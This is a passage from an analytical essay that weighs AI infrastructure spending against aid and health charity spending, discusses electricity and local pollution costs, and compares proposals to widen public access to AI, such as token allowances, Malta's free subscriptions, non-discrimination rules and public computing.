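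That is a good reason not to treat investment as proof of social value, but it doesn't show that the money is wasted. Blakeley also says the monopoly bet is failing because there are too many American rivals and cheap Chinese models, and predicts a crash that would make computing extremely cheap. Many people would lose jobs and savings, but users would pay less for computing than investors spent to provide it.

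Jacobin published the same essay as *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026), but people are clearly asking for it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold. Some of that demand exists because investors keep prices low.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies should build more AI infrastructure, which they expect to shape the global balance of power. They also warn that authoritarian governments tend to hide failures, so a catastrophic accident would be more likely if those governments led the AI race. If that is right, spending less would make democracies somewhat less secure, and a comparison with health charities leaves this out. But much of this benefit comes from being ahead of rivals, and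 neither China nor the United States gets further ahead if both build twice as fast.

### How large the sums are

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what the four biggest spenders expect to invest in 2026. The table compares their plans with spending on aid and health. The aid figure comes from the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries. GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar and directs donations to them.

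| Spending | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| All four companies | 720–740 |
| Official development aid, 2025 | 174 |
| World Health Organization, base budget | 2.1 |
| Grants and donations directed by GiveWell, 2025 | 0.43 |

From July to September the four companies spent $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day, which is more than the World Health Organization's base budget for a year. Aid fell by 23% in 2025 after inflation, the largest annual drop on record, and the OECD expects it to fall another 5.8% in 2026.

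The company totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter, and the rest included warehouses. The totals also leave out other builders, such as Oracle and the Chinese companies.

The comparison is also complicated because the machines last for years, while an aid budget pays for one year's work. Google told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres that last 7 to 40. If the same split applied to all $730 billion and the buildings lasted 20 years, each year of use would cost about $92 billion. That is the fairer figure to compare with a year of benefits from AI, though the full $730 billion is the right one for asking what else the companies could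 have done with their cash in 2026.

### Training, inference and everything else

A cut in spending would affect different people depending on what the computing is used for. Less inference would mean fewer or slower answers for today's users, while less training would mean weaker models later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent more on training that year ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion).

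OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that still goes to inference, inference spending comes to about $25 a year for each of its roughly one billion users, though businesses account for much of the use. This $50 billion shouldn't be added to the $730 billion, because OpenAI rents most of its machines from companies including Microsoft and Amazon.

The leading AI developers are not the main users of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. An objection to chatbots therefore applies to only part of what the $730 billion pays for.

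### Where private money would go instead

If Amazon cancelled a data centre, it would probably invest the money in something else, borrow less or return the money to shareholders. The money wouldn't go to a malaria charity, because Amazon is building data centres that it expects to earn back what it spends. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

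Shareholders could give away the money from a cancelled data centre, but they would keep most of it. Americans give about 2% of national income to charity, and about 6% of that goes to international causes. At those rates, shareholders would give international causes about $1.2 million of every $1 billion.

Some of the money is also borrowed or already promised. Fortune (2026) reported in April that technology companies borrowed $182 billion in 2025, twice as much as the year before. Lenders want repayment with interest, and giving away bed nets earns no revenue to repay them. Google alone has committed to $924 billion in future purchases, so even new management with different priorities couldn't quickly redirect all of its spending.

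A critic can reply that governments could tax the money and spend it on something better. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) argues that the build-out was never a pure market outcome, because it rests on subsidies, tax rates, public infrastructure and weak regulation. That makes premise 2 a claim about what governments could do, and they could certainly tax these companies. But governments have been cutting aid for reasons unrelated to spending on data centres. American aid fell by 57% in 2025. Total aid fell by about $41 billion, as much as the four companies now spend in 18 days.

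### Where the argument is strongest

Premise 2 is much stronger for public money. Virginia has more data centres than any other American state and exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state's legislative auditors estimated that the exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Virginia couldn't have collected all of that, because some companies would have built elsewhere, but it could have spent the rest on schools or hospitals. Since public money would usually go to local services like these, the comparison in premise 3 should be with them rather than with malaria prevention.

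The argument is also strong for physical resources in short supply. What one buyer takes is unavailable to others, however the first buyer would otherwise have spent its money. Data centres have already made home computers more expensive by outbidding other buyers for memory chips.

Skilled people are scarce too, and an engineer who spends a year making a shopping agent faster can't spend that year on scientific AI. Dubach (2026) argues in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that the industry puts too much into chatbots and too little into AI for science. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, trained for 11 days on 128 of Google's chips at an estimated cost of under $1 million. That figure leaves out the researchers' salaries and the failed experiments, but it suggests that scientific AI depends more on talented people than on enormous data centres.

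### Electricity as a social cost

A private investment can use up something that other people need, and electricity is the clearest example. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that data centres take green energy from other uses. If a new data centre buys the output of an existing wind farm, a gas plant may have to run longer to supply everyone else.

AI's total energy use is easy to exaggerate. Blakeley cites an estimate that AI accounts for 1.1% of the world's energy demand and uses more energy than the United Kingdom. The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres, with or without AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is more than Britain's electricity use, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy a country like Britain consumes, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile. The blog Still Water cites an industry figure that AI makes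 up only about 20% of data-centre use, with much of the rest going to things like advertising, video and cryptocurrency. AI's share is likely to rise, since the agency expects data centres' total electricity use to double by 2030, mostly because of AI.

Global totals matter less to people who live near a power plant. *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026) describes the data centres that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis and powered with dozens of gas turbines. Most of the turbines ran for about a year without air-quality permits, near a community that already had Tennessee's highest rate of emergency visits for asthma. Residents live with the pollution whether or not they use xAI's chatbot. LeFlore sees the same division elsewhere, where shareholders profit while neighbours, electricity customers and taxpayers bear the burden.

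The April article in Fortune reports research that puts data centres' environmental and health costs at $25 billion. That is a lot of harm, but it is about 3% of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. The companies could pay for the damage, or prevent it, and still build nearly everything they plan to.

### What 1% would buy

Suppose that a government did manage to take 1% of the four companies' 2026 spending, or $7.3 billion, and gave it to the most effective health charities. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates what it cost to save a life through each of four programmes from 2022 to 2024:

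| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 |
| Bed nets | $5,500 |

At those rates the money would save between 1.3 million lives ($7.3 billion ÷ $5,500) and 2.1 million ($7.3 billion ÷ $3,500).

A malaria programme with $7.3 billion couldn't save 1.3 million lives in a year, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. At about $6 each, that money would buy 1.2 billion nets, roughly one for every person in sub-Saharan Africa, although two people often share a net and many already have one. GiveWell finds programmes that save lives at a low cost by choosing places where many children die of something cheap to prevent. Once those places have enough nets, further money has to go to places with less malaria or worse roads, or to an illness that costs more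 to treat.

There are signs of this limit at much smaller sums. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*, but only $125 million went to its four top programmes, down from $302 million in 2024. GiveWell attributes the drop to how much funding those programmes needed that year, not to a lower opinion of them. In May, GiveWell (2026) described how its malaria team searches for large gaps in bed-net coverage, some of which aid cuts may have widened. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of GiveWell's recommendations, expects that with its 2026 grants, the last dollar GiveWell spends will do roughly as much good as the minimum Coefficient Giving accepts per dollar from its other grants.

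Even so, premise 3 would still hold if the average cost of saving a life rose tenfold, to $45,000, because 1% would still save about 160,000 lives a year. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes, so there would be enough people to help.

Larger sums would need different uses. In *What $1.5 trillion for the Pentagon could fund instead*, Semler puts the yearly cost of ending world hunger at $93 billion and of ending extreme poverty at $318 billion. Together these equal a little over half of the four companies' spending. Cash transfers can absorb far more funding than bed nets can, but these totals assume the help reaches its recipients, which is difficult in a war zone or under a hostile government.

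### What the world would lose

Premise 4 is the hardest to judge because most of the expected gains from AI are still in the future.

Some benefits already reach poor people, such as fewer treatment errors in Nairobi clinics and better weather warnings. New medicines will take longer. AI may find a promising drug in weeks, but the trials usually take years, and only about one in ten drugs that enter them is approved. A patent can then keep the price high for years. Someone in rural Uganda may therefore wait a decade or two for a drug that AI discovers today, while a bed net bought now could protect that person's child next year.

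Scientists' use of AI is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6% of them, the acknowledgement credited AI with a substantial contribution. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge the use of language models. These figures show that researchers find AI useful, but they don't measure how much a faster proof or paper is worth to anyone else.

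Forecasts of how much AI will raise incomes vary widely. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. A year later the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over a similar period. Both forecasts predate the AI agents of 2026, which makes the lower one seem less reliable. Much of any gain will first go to shareholders and to people in rich countries. If a 1% rise in income does everyone the same amount of good, a dollar does almost 90 times as much good for someone on Uganda's average income as for someone on America's.

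A rough calculation shows what premise 4 depends on. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, keeping purchases 1% lower would delay the build-out by about four days. If AI eventually prevents a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, that delay would cause about 66,000 additional deaths, but only once. The diverted money would save 160,000 lives every year, even if saving a life cost ten times GiveWell's current figure.

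On these assumptions, the health programmes do much more good, even though the calculation favours AI by leaving out how hospitals and drug trials also limit how fast its benefits arrive. Spending on AI would do more good only if its benefits were much larger than assumed, or if charities ran out of good uses for the money much sooner. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure most diseases can reasonably reject premise 4, and someone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous may count a delay as a benefit. The calculation also works only for small cuts, because suddenly halving investment could bankrupt suppliers and end the growth instead of postponing it.

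If computing were cut sharply, people who use AI for free might lose out first, as they often do when capacity is short. The cut could therefore worsen the unequal access that many critics of the build-out also object to.

### Promises to give the profits away

Defenders of the build-out can reply that its profits will pay for good causes later. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Blakeley says Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $1 trillion. If each co-founder owned 1% of the company at that valuation, the pledges would come to $56 billion, about 130 times what GiveWell directed in 2025. OpenAI's non-profit foundation received a stake in the company worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI.

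Money made in technology has saved lives before. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization promised $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2023 to 2025, and GiveWell recorded $100 million in each of those years.

But the pledged shares could lose most of their value before anyone sells them, and a donor who waits until 2040 can't help a child who catches malaria in 2027. Donors also choose the causes, and money for AI research or an old university would do little for the people in GiveWell's figures. An anthropologist writing for Common Dreams says that technology companies send relatively little to wider communities through their well-publicised giving. That criticism concerns corporate programmes more than founders' personal fortunes, but it is a reason to measure giving by grants made rather than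 by announcements.

The reply also conflicts with the hope that AI will be cheap for everyone, because competition keeps prices low by reducing profits, which leaves less money to give away.

### One person's question

None of this is a reason to avoid asking a chatbot about a wilting tomato plant. The answer costs a fraction of a cent, or a few cents if the model does a lot of reasoning. If a free user asked 500 fewer questions a month, OpenAI would save about $3.60 a year at the list price of GPT-6 Luna, and it wouldn't give that money to a malaria charity.

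A text question also uses little electricity. Google said in 2025 that a typical one to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, 500 questions use about as much as boiling a litre of water. The figure leaves out training, and an agent that works for an hour uses far more.

Ordinary chat costs little even in total. If a billion people asked that many questions, the bill would be $3.6 billion a year, about half a percent of the four companies' capital spending. Companies cite their user numbers when they raise money, so each user does encourage investors very slightly. But someone who thinks the build-out is a mistake can still use a chatbot without contradiction, just as someone who opposes a new motorway can drive on it.

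Subscribers can more realistically give the money to charity instead. ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year, which would buy about 40 bed nets. People could also donate what they spend on a streaming service or a gym membership.

### Narrower claims that survive

The full argument fails for most private investment, because the money wouldn't go to the better use. Some weaker claims are much easier to defend.

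One argument is that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* proposes taxing AI computation, partly so that companies bear more of its energy and environmental costs. If the charge matched the damage, governments would not have to decide whether a data centre is worth more than a clinic, because companies would build only the data centres that were worth their full cost. A tax on all computation would be cruder because it would charge a data centre running on new solar power as much as one running on unlicensed gas turbines.

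One argument is that governments shouldn't subsidise data centres without comparing them with other uses of the money. The Climate and Community Institute wants a national investment authority and a public power authority to build for social needs instead. Public bodies can choose badly too, but even without a new authority, a legislature can ask what a tax exemption costs and what else the state could do with the money.

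The case for sending more money to health programmes is also strong, but it has little to do with AI. Semler's figures for hunger and poverty come from a criticism of a $1.5 trillion military budget, which is twice the four companies' investment and is already public money. Reversing the 2025 cut in aid would cost governments $41 billion a year and would not require closing any data centres.

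## Proposals to widen access and what each would cost

Most people with a phone can already ask a good chatbot ordinary questions. The remaining gaps in access are mostly in running long jobs on the best models and in the terms sellers set. Proposals to close these gaps differ on what society owes people: a minimum amount of AI use, fair terms from the companies that sell it, or the means to run models themselves.

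OpenAI favours guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access to AI. Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, an essay setting out the company's position, compares AI to electricity and clean water but says a "Right to AI" doesn't mean unmediated access to the most advanced systems. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes a similar statement from the company's April 2026 policy paper, that taking part in the economy should not depend on having the most powerful models. Free ChatGPT already comes close to this standard, so it is an easy one for OpenAI to propose. But OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, written for G20 ministers, warns that established companies could pull further ahead if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, and a right to basic chat wouldn't prevent that.

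*The Right to AI* (2025) argues that people affected by AI should have a say in how it is built and governed, which an allowance of tokens wouldn't give them.

A guaranteed minimum also can't deliver benefits that depend on having a better model than someone else. Even if a government promises every tenant a model that understands leases, it can't ensure that the model will be better than the landlord's.

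The table matches the main proposals to the barriers they address. The costs are rough, and the workings follow.

| Proposal | Main barrier | Public cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 of tokens a month for US adults | Price and quota | $31 billion a year |
| Basic chat for everyone on Earth | Price | $30 billion a year |
| Malta's free subscriptions | Price and skill | At most €9 million so far |
| Non-discrimination rule | Dependence on a few owners | Regulators and courts |
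| US public computing, as first planned | Price of hardware | $430 million a year |
| A small public model | Language and dependence | Tens of millions of dollars |

None of these proposals would give a small security company access to Mythos, because access depends on Anthropic's permission. A non-discrimination rule might help if it made Anthropic treat similar applicants alike.

### A federal floor of tokens

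Kevin Frazier's article in Tech Policy Press proposes that Congress create an AI Access Fund and have the Treasury buy tokens in bulk. Every American would get a monthly allowance to spend with any certified provider. He gives the example of Maria, who runs a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, and her insurer used it to deny a claim.

Frazier doesn't say how large the allowance should be. At $10 a month for about 260 million adults, the cost would be:

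$10 × 12 months × 260 million ≈ $31 billion a year

This is what $10 buys at list prices, using the same typical answer and 20-step agent task as before:

| Model | Answers | or agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 16,700 | 159 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 830 | 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 210 | 2 |

The allowance is worth most to someone who occasionally needs a much better model than the free one. Nobody needs 16,700 answers a month, and free ChatGPT users already have unlimited text chats with an earlier version of Luna. Maria could ask Astra more than 30 questions about a 40-page lease, even if it processed the whole lease each time. She would then have the same model as her landlord's lawyer for the document that matters most to her. Evictions are rare, so it would help if unused tokens carried over. A year's allowance would cover 27 of the agent tasks on Astra.

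Covering only poorer people would cost much less. Covering the roughly one-tenth of American adults who live below the official poverty line would cost $3.1 billion a year, and covering the roughly one-quarter who live below twice that line would cost $7.8 billion. The government could also save money by paying only for tokens that people use. Microsoft estimates that a third of working-age Americans use AI, and at that rate the universal version would cost about $10 billion.

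One of the two funding sources Frazier suggests is the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service and pays out roughly $8 billion a year. The full floor would cost almost four times that, and the $7.8 billion version would use up nearly all of it. Taking money from broadband could also leave some of the people the floor is meant to help without internet access.

The other source of funding is a charge on the revenue of large AI companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler cite an estimate that payments for access to AI models tripled in a year to more than $37 billion in 2025. If these payments tripled again in 2026, the full floor would take 28% of them and the $7.8 billion version would take 7%. The companies would probably pass some of the charge on to paying customers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on use at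 the point of sale, which would raise prices more directly.

### Falling prices and missing skills

Critics of the floor can reply that prices are falling anyway. If the cost of a given level of AI keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the answers that $31 billion buys today will cost between $300 million and $1.2 billion in two years. Two years is not long for Congress to pass a law and set up a fund. This is a good reason not to promise a fixed sum for a decade, but falling prices don't help Maria this month, and her landlord's lawyer can still move on to something newer.

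Frazier argues that public money wouldn't have to flow to a few firms, because people could choose their provider as they choose a bank. A company that hosts open-weight models could compete for the money if it got certified. But large companies can meet complicated certification rules more easily than small ones, and Congress might not want to pay for Chinese models such as K3, even if they ran on American servers.

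A more serious problem is that many people who don't use AI aren't short of tokens. *Is There an AI Divide?* (2026), a post on the telecoms consultant's blog POTs and PANs, cites a poll in which 41% of Americans said they actively distrust AI systems. Tennessee pupils with access to an AI tutor seldom used it. The same blog reports that only about 3% of US households pay for AI. Public money would therefore rarely replace what people already spend, but it may also be that few people want more AI than they already get for free.

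Training addresses that barrier more directly, and companies and governments are spending much less on it. Axios reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped pool $500 million in June 2026 for RAISE US, a programme to retrain workers. That is less than $2 per American adult. According to OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility*, the company's online courses have engaged about 3.5 million people, though "engaged" could include people who only opened a course.

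People without the skill to use AI can also benefit if someone uses it for them, as the patients in Nairobi did. The United States has roughly 10,000 civil legal-aid lawyers, and a $200 monthly plan for each would cost $24 million a year, less than a thousandth of the full floor. Those plans might help tenants facing eviction more than an allowance the tenants would have to learn to use, although legal aid already turns away many people for lack of staff.

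### A share of the computing

TechSpot quotes Sam Altman wondering on a podcast whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

A share and an allowance change differently over time. An allowance of a fixed number of tokens covers the same amount of text every year. An allowance of a fixed sum of money buys more as prices fall, but so does a law firm's budget. A fixed share of all computing would grow with the total, so its owner wouldn't fall further behind. Only the share directly addresses Wheeler's worry that prices can fall without closing the gap.

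Each person's share would be small, though. If OpenAI spends about $25 billion on inference this year, dividing all of it equally among 8.2 billion people would give each about $3 worth, or 25 cents a month, and leave nothing for paying customers. At Luna's list price, 500 answers a month for everyone on Earth would cost about $30 billion a year, slightly less than giving every American adult $10 a month. Giving everyone in the world $10 a month would cost $984 billion a year, more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026.

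The right to resell makes the idea more useful to poor people, because someone with no use for AI could take the money. But it also makes the idea close to a cash payment whose value depends on the price of computing, and a government could pay cash instead. Frazier objects that a single private company would control the resource. He also rejects Mark Zuckerberg's proposal to distribute AI through a "dynamic auction system", because an auction guarantees nobody anything.

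In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman raises a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth only as a possibility, and says that relentlessly lowering the cost of AI might achieve the same result. In March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026), he described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water. Water companies usually have to serve everyone in their area at regulated prices, so Altman's comparison gives governments a reason to ask the same of OpenAI.

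### Subscriptions paid for by governments

Malta has gone furthest with this approach. In May 2026 it began offering a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot to residents and citizens aged 14 or over who complete an online course. The course takes about two hours, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026), and is available in Maltese and English.

In the first seven weeks, 15,839 people finished the course and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. The number finishing each week had dropped from more than 2,000 to fewer than 1,000. Those who had finished made up 5.6%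 of Malta's population, which is about 574,250 according to Çelebi's *OpenAI offers free ChatGPT Plus to all Malta residents* (2026). That is a modest response to an offer worth €276 a year for two hours' work. It supports the view that price isn't what holds most people back, although some may not have heard of the offer and the course may have put others off.

The price Malta is paying OpenAI is not public. Illum reports that the economy minister refused to publish the agreement, citing commercial secrets, but offered to show it to an opposition MP in confidence. heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free* gives the normal price of ChatGPT Plus as €23 a month. At that price, 32,000 subscriptions would cost €8.8 million a year. Covering the whole population would cost €158 million a year, more than the €100 million announced in Malta's budget for all digital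 technology.

A government might pay much less than the retail price. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Altman and a British minister had discussed giving everyone in the UK ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That is about £29 a person per year, an eighth of the retail price, though the two sides never made a deal.

A company has good reason to offer a deal like Malta's, because after the free year thousands of Maltese people will have an assistant tailored to their habits and will have to pay to keep it. Malta lets them choose between two products, which is better than one but far less open than Frazier's floor. The government has announced numbers of certificates, but not whether people use their subscriptions or benefit from them.

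Malaysia's scheme is smaller relative to its population. According to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026), the country's prime minister promised free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, which is between 1 and 2% of Malaysians that age. At $20 a month each, the subscriptions would cost $24 million a year.

### Fair terms from sellers

Tom Wheeler's main remedy is to regulate the companies that sell AI. In May 2026, he and Asad Ramzanali proposed that governments ban model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. Under the proposal, providers couldn't cut off or slow down customers for competing with them, or use customers' data to copy those customers' products.

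Ramzanali and Wheeler's main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Claude. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company joining a rival. Many other firms also depend on a large AI developer. They report that nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 class at Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, were built around AI, and nearly all of those relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

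The rule would cost taxpayers little, because it needs regulators and courts rather than subsidies. The cost would fall mainly on AI companies, which would have to serve rivals even when computing capacity is short. They could respond by keeping their newest models for their own products, which would treat all outside developers equally by giving none of them access. That would be expensive, though, because the companies earn billions from selling access.

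Governments have applied similar rules to railways and telephone companies for over a century. The word "unjust" leaves room for ordinary differences such as discounts for large orders, but people would have to argue in court over what it covers. Such a rule can also be unstable. The US communications regulator adopted its open internet order under Wheeler's leadership, as he recalls in *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (2026). His successors repealed it in 2017, a later commission restored the policy in 2024, and a court struck it down in January 2025. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans large platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

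Households would benefit from this rule only indirectly, if start-ups that survived because of it offered better or cheaper products, and people who can't pay would not benefit at all.

### Public computing

Researchers and start-ups often need to train or modify models, which a chatbot subscription doesn't let them do. Public computing programmes give them time on expensive machines.

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. Government agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contribute computing, and researchers apply for it. By late 2025 it had supported several hundred projects. In 2023, a federal task force proposed a full version costing $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now spend $2.6 billion in little more than a day, so the programme can help university groups do useful research but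 not build a frontier model.

India has a larger programme for both companies and researchers. In March 2024 its government approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for AI, almost half for computing. Private data centres supply the chips and the government pays up to 40% of the bill. By late 2025 users could rent more than 38,000 chips for an average of about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour each. Sixteen chips at that price would cost $12 an hour, compared with the $69 that Featherless gives for the sixteen H200s needed to run K3. This comparison overstates the saving, because India's average includes older and weaker chips.

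One of the biggest early awards went to Sarvam, a start-up building models for Indian languages, which received 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a subsidy of about $12 million. If such models work well, they could help people who will never apply for computing time. Better local-language models seem to have raised AI use in Japan and South Korea, although some Indian languages have much less training text.

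Governments that choose which companies get cheap chips may choose badly, and during a shortage they take chips that someone else would have used. A programme open to many small applicants reduces the damage from any one bad choice, but each applicant gets fewer machines.

Politics can delay such plans, as it did in California. A 2024 bill would have created CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups, but the governor vetoed it. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out that OpenAI, which now calls for a right to AI, lobbied for the veto. The bill also contained safety rules, so OpenAI may not have objected to the cluster itself. A 2025 law revived CalCompute, but only set up a group to plan it.

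### Public and open-weight models

A public institution can also build a model and give it away. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods open. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Training it took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $26 million at Featherless's rate for H200s.

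Apertus is much weaker than K3 or the models in free chatbots, so few people would choose it for help with a lease. It is most useful to people who need to inspect or adapt a model, or who speak a language that commercial developers neglect. A public model as capable as K3 would cost far more, and governments would have to keep replacing it.

Governments could host an existing open-weight model. One host can serve a whole country, so the critics' objection that open weights help only people who can host them is true only of local deployment. Judging by vLLM's test, a public host that kept its machines busy half the time could supply $10 worth of K3 for about $4.50, plus staff costs. Private hosts can do the same, so a public one makes most sense where private companies refuse to sell or where a government wants to keep sensitive records off those companies' machines.

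Open weights also reduce dependence on a few owners, though hackers can use them too.

### What rural electrification suggests

Frazier and Axios both compare unequal access to AI with unequal access to electricity a century ago. According to Axios, nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity by 1930, compared with roughly 10% of farms. Private companies saw little profit in building long lines to scattered customers. In 1935 the government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans, mostly to farmer-owned cooperatives. Simpler designs cut the cost of a mile of line from as much as $2,000 to less than $1,000. By the early 1950s about 90% of farms had electricity.

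*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2015) found that the loans raised crop production and helped keep farmland from losing value, but had much smaller effects outside farming. This supports Frazier's claim that public money can spread a useful technology faster than the market would.

The comparison with electricity is weaker in explaining why people lack access. Farmers had no electricity because connecting each additional farm was expensive. Serving AI to someone who already has a phone and a signal costs almost nothing, and companies already do it for free in remote places. The modern equivalent of the power line is the internet connection, for which the US has a $42.5 billion programme, according to New America. A full token floor would cost the same amount every 16 months.

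The comparison with rural electrification is stronger when it comes to teaching people to use the technology. Many farm families had never used an electric stove or pump, so the agency lent money for wiring and appliances and sent a travelling show around the country to demonstrate them. Malta's course serves a similar purpose, though the benefits of AI are less immediately obvious than the savings from an electric pump were to a farmer.

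Farmers also repaid the loans, so the programme cost far less than it lent. That worked because power lines last for decades. Tokens are used up, so someone has to pay for a token floor every month. A cooperative could borrow to buy its own machine. Spread over six years, the $740,000 hardware for K3 costs about $10,300 a month. With 1,000 member households, each would pay slightly over $10 a month, before interest, electricity and staff, for roughly what a host would sell them for $9. A cooperative several times larger could beat that price if its members kept the machine busy, and no company could cut them off.
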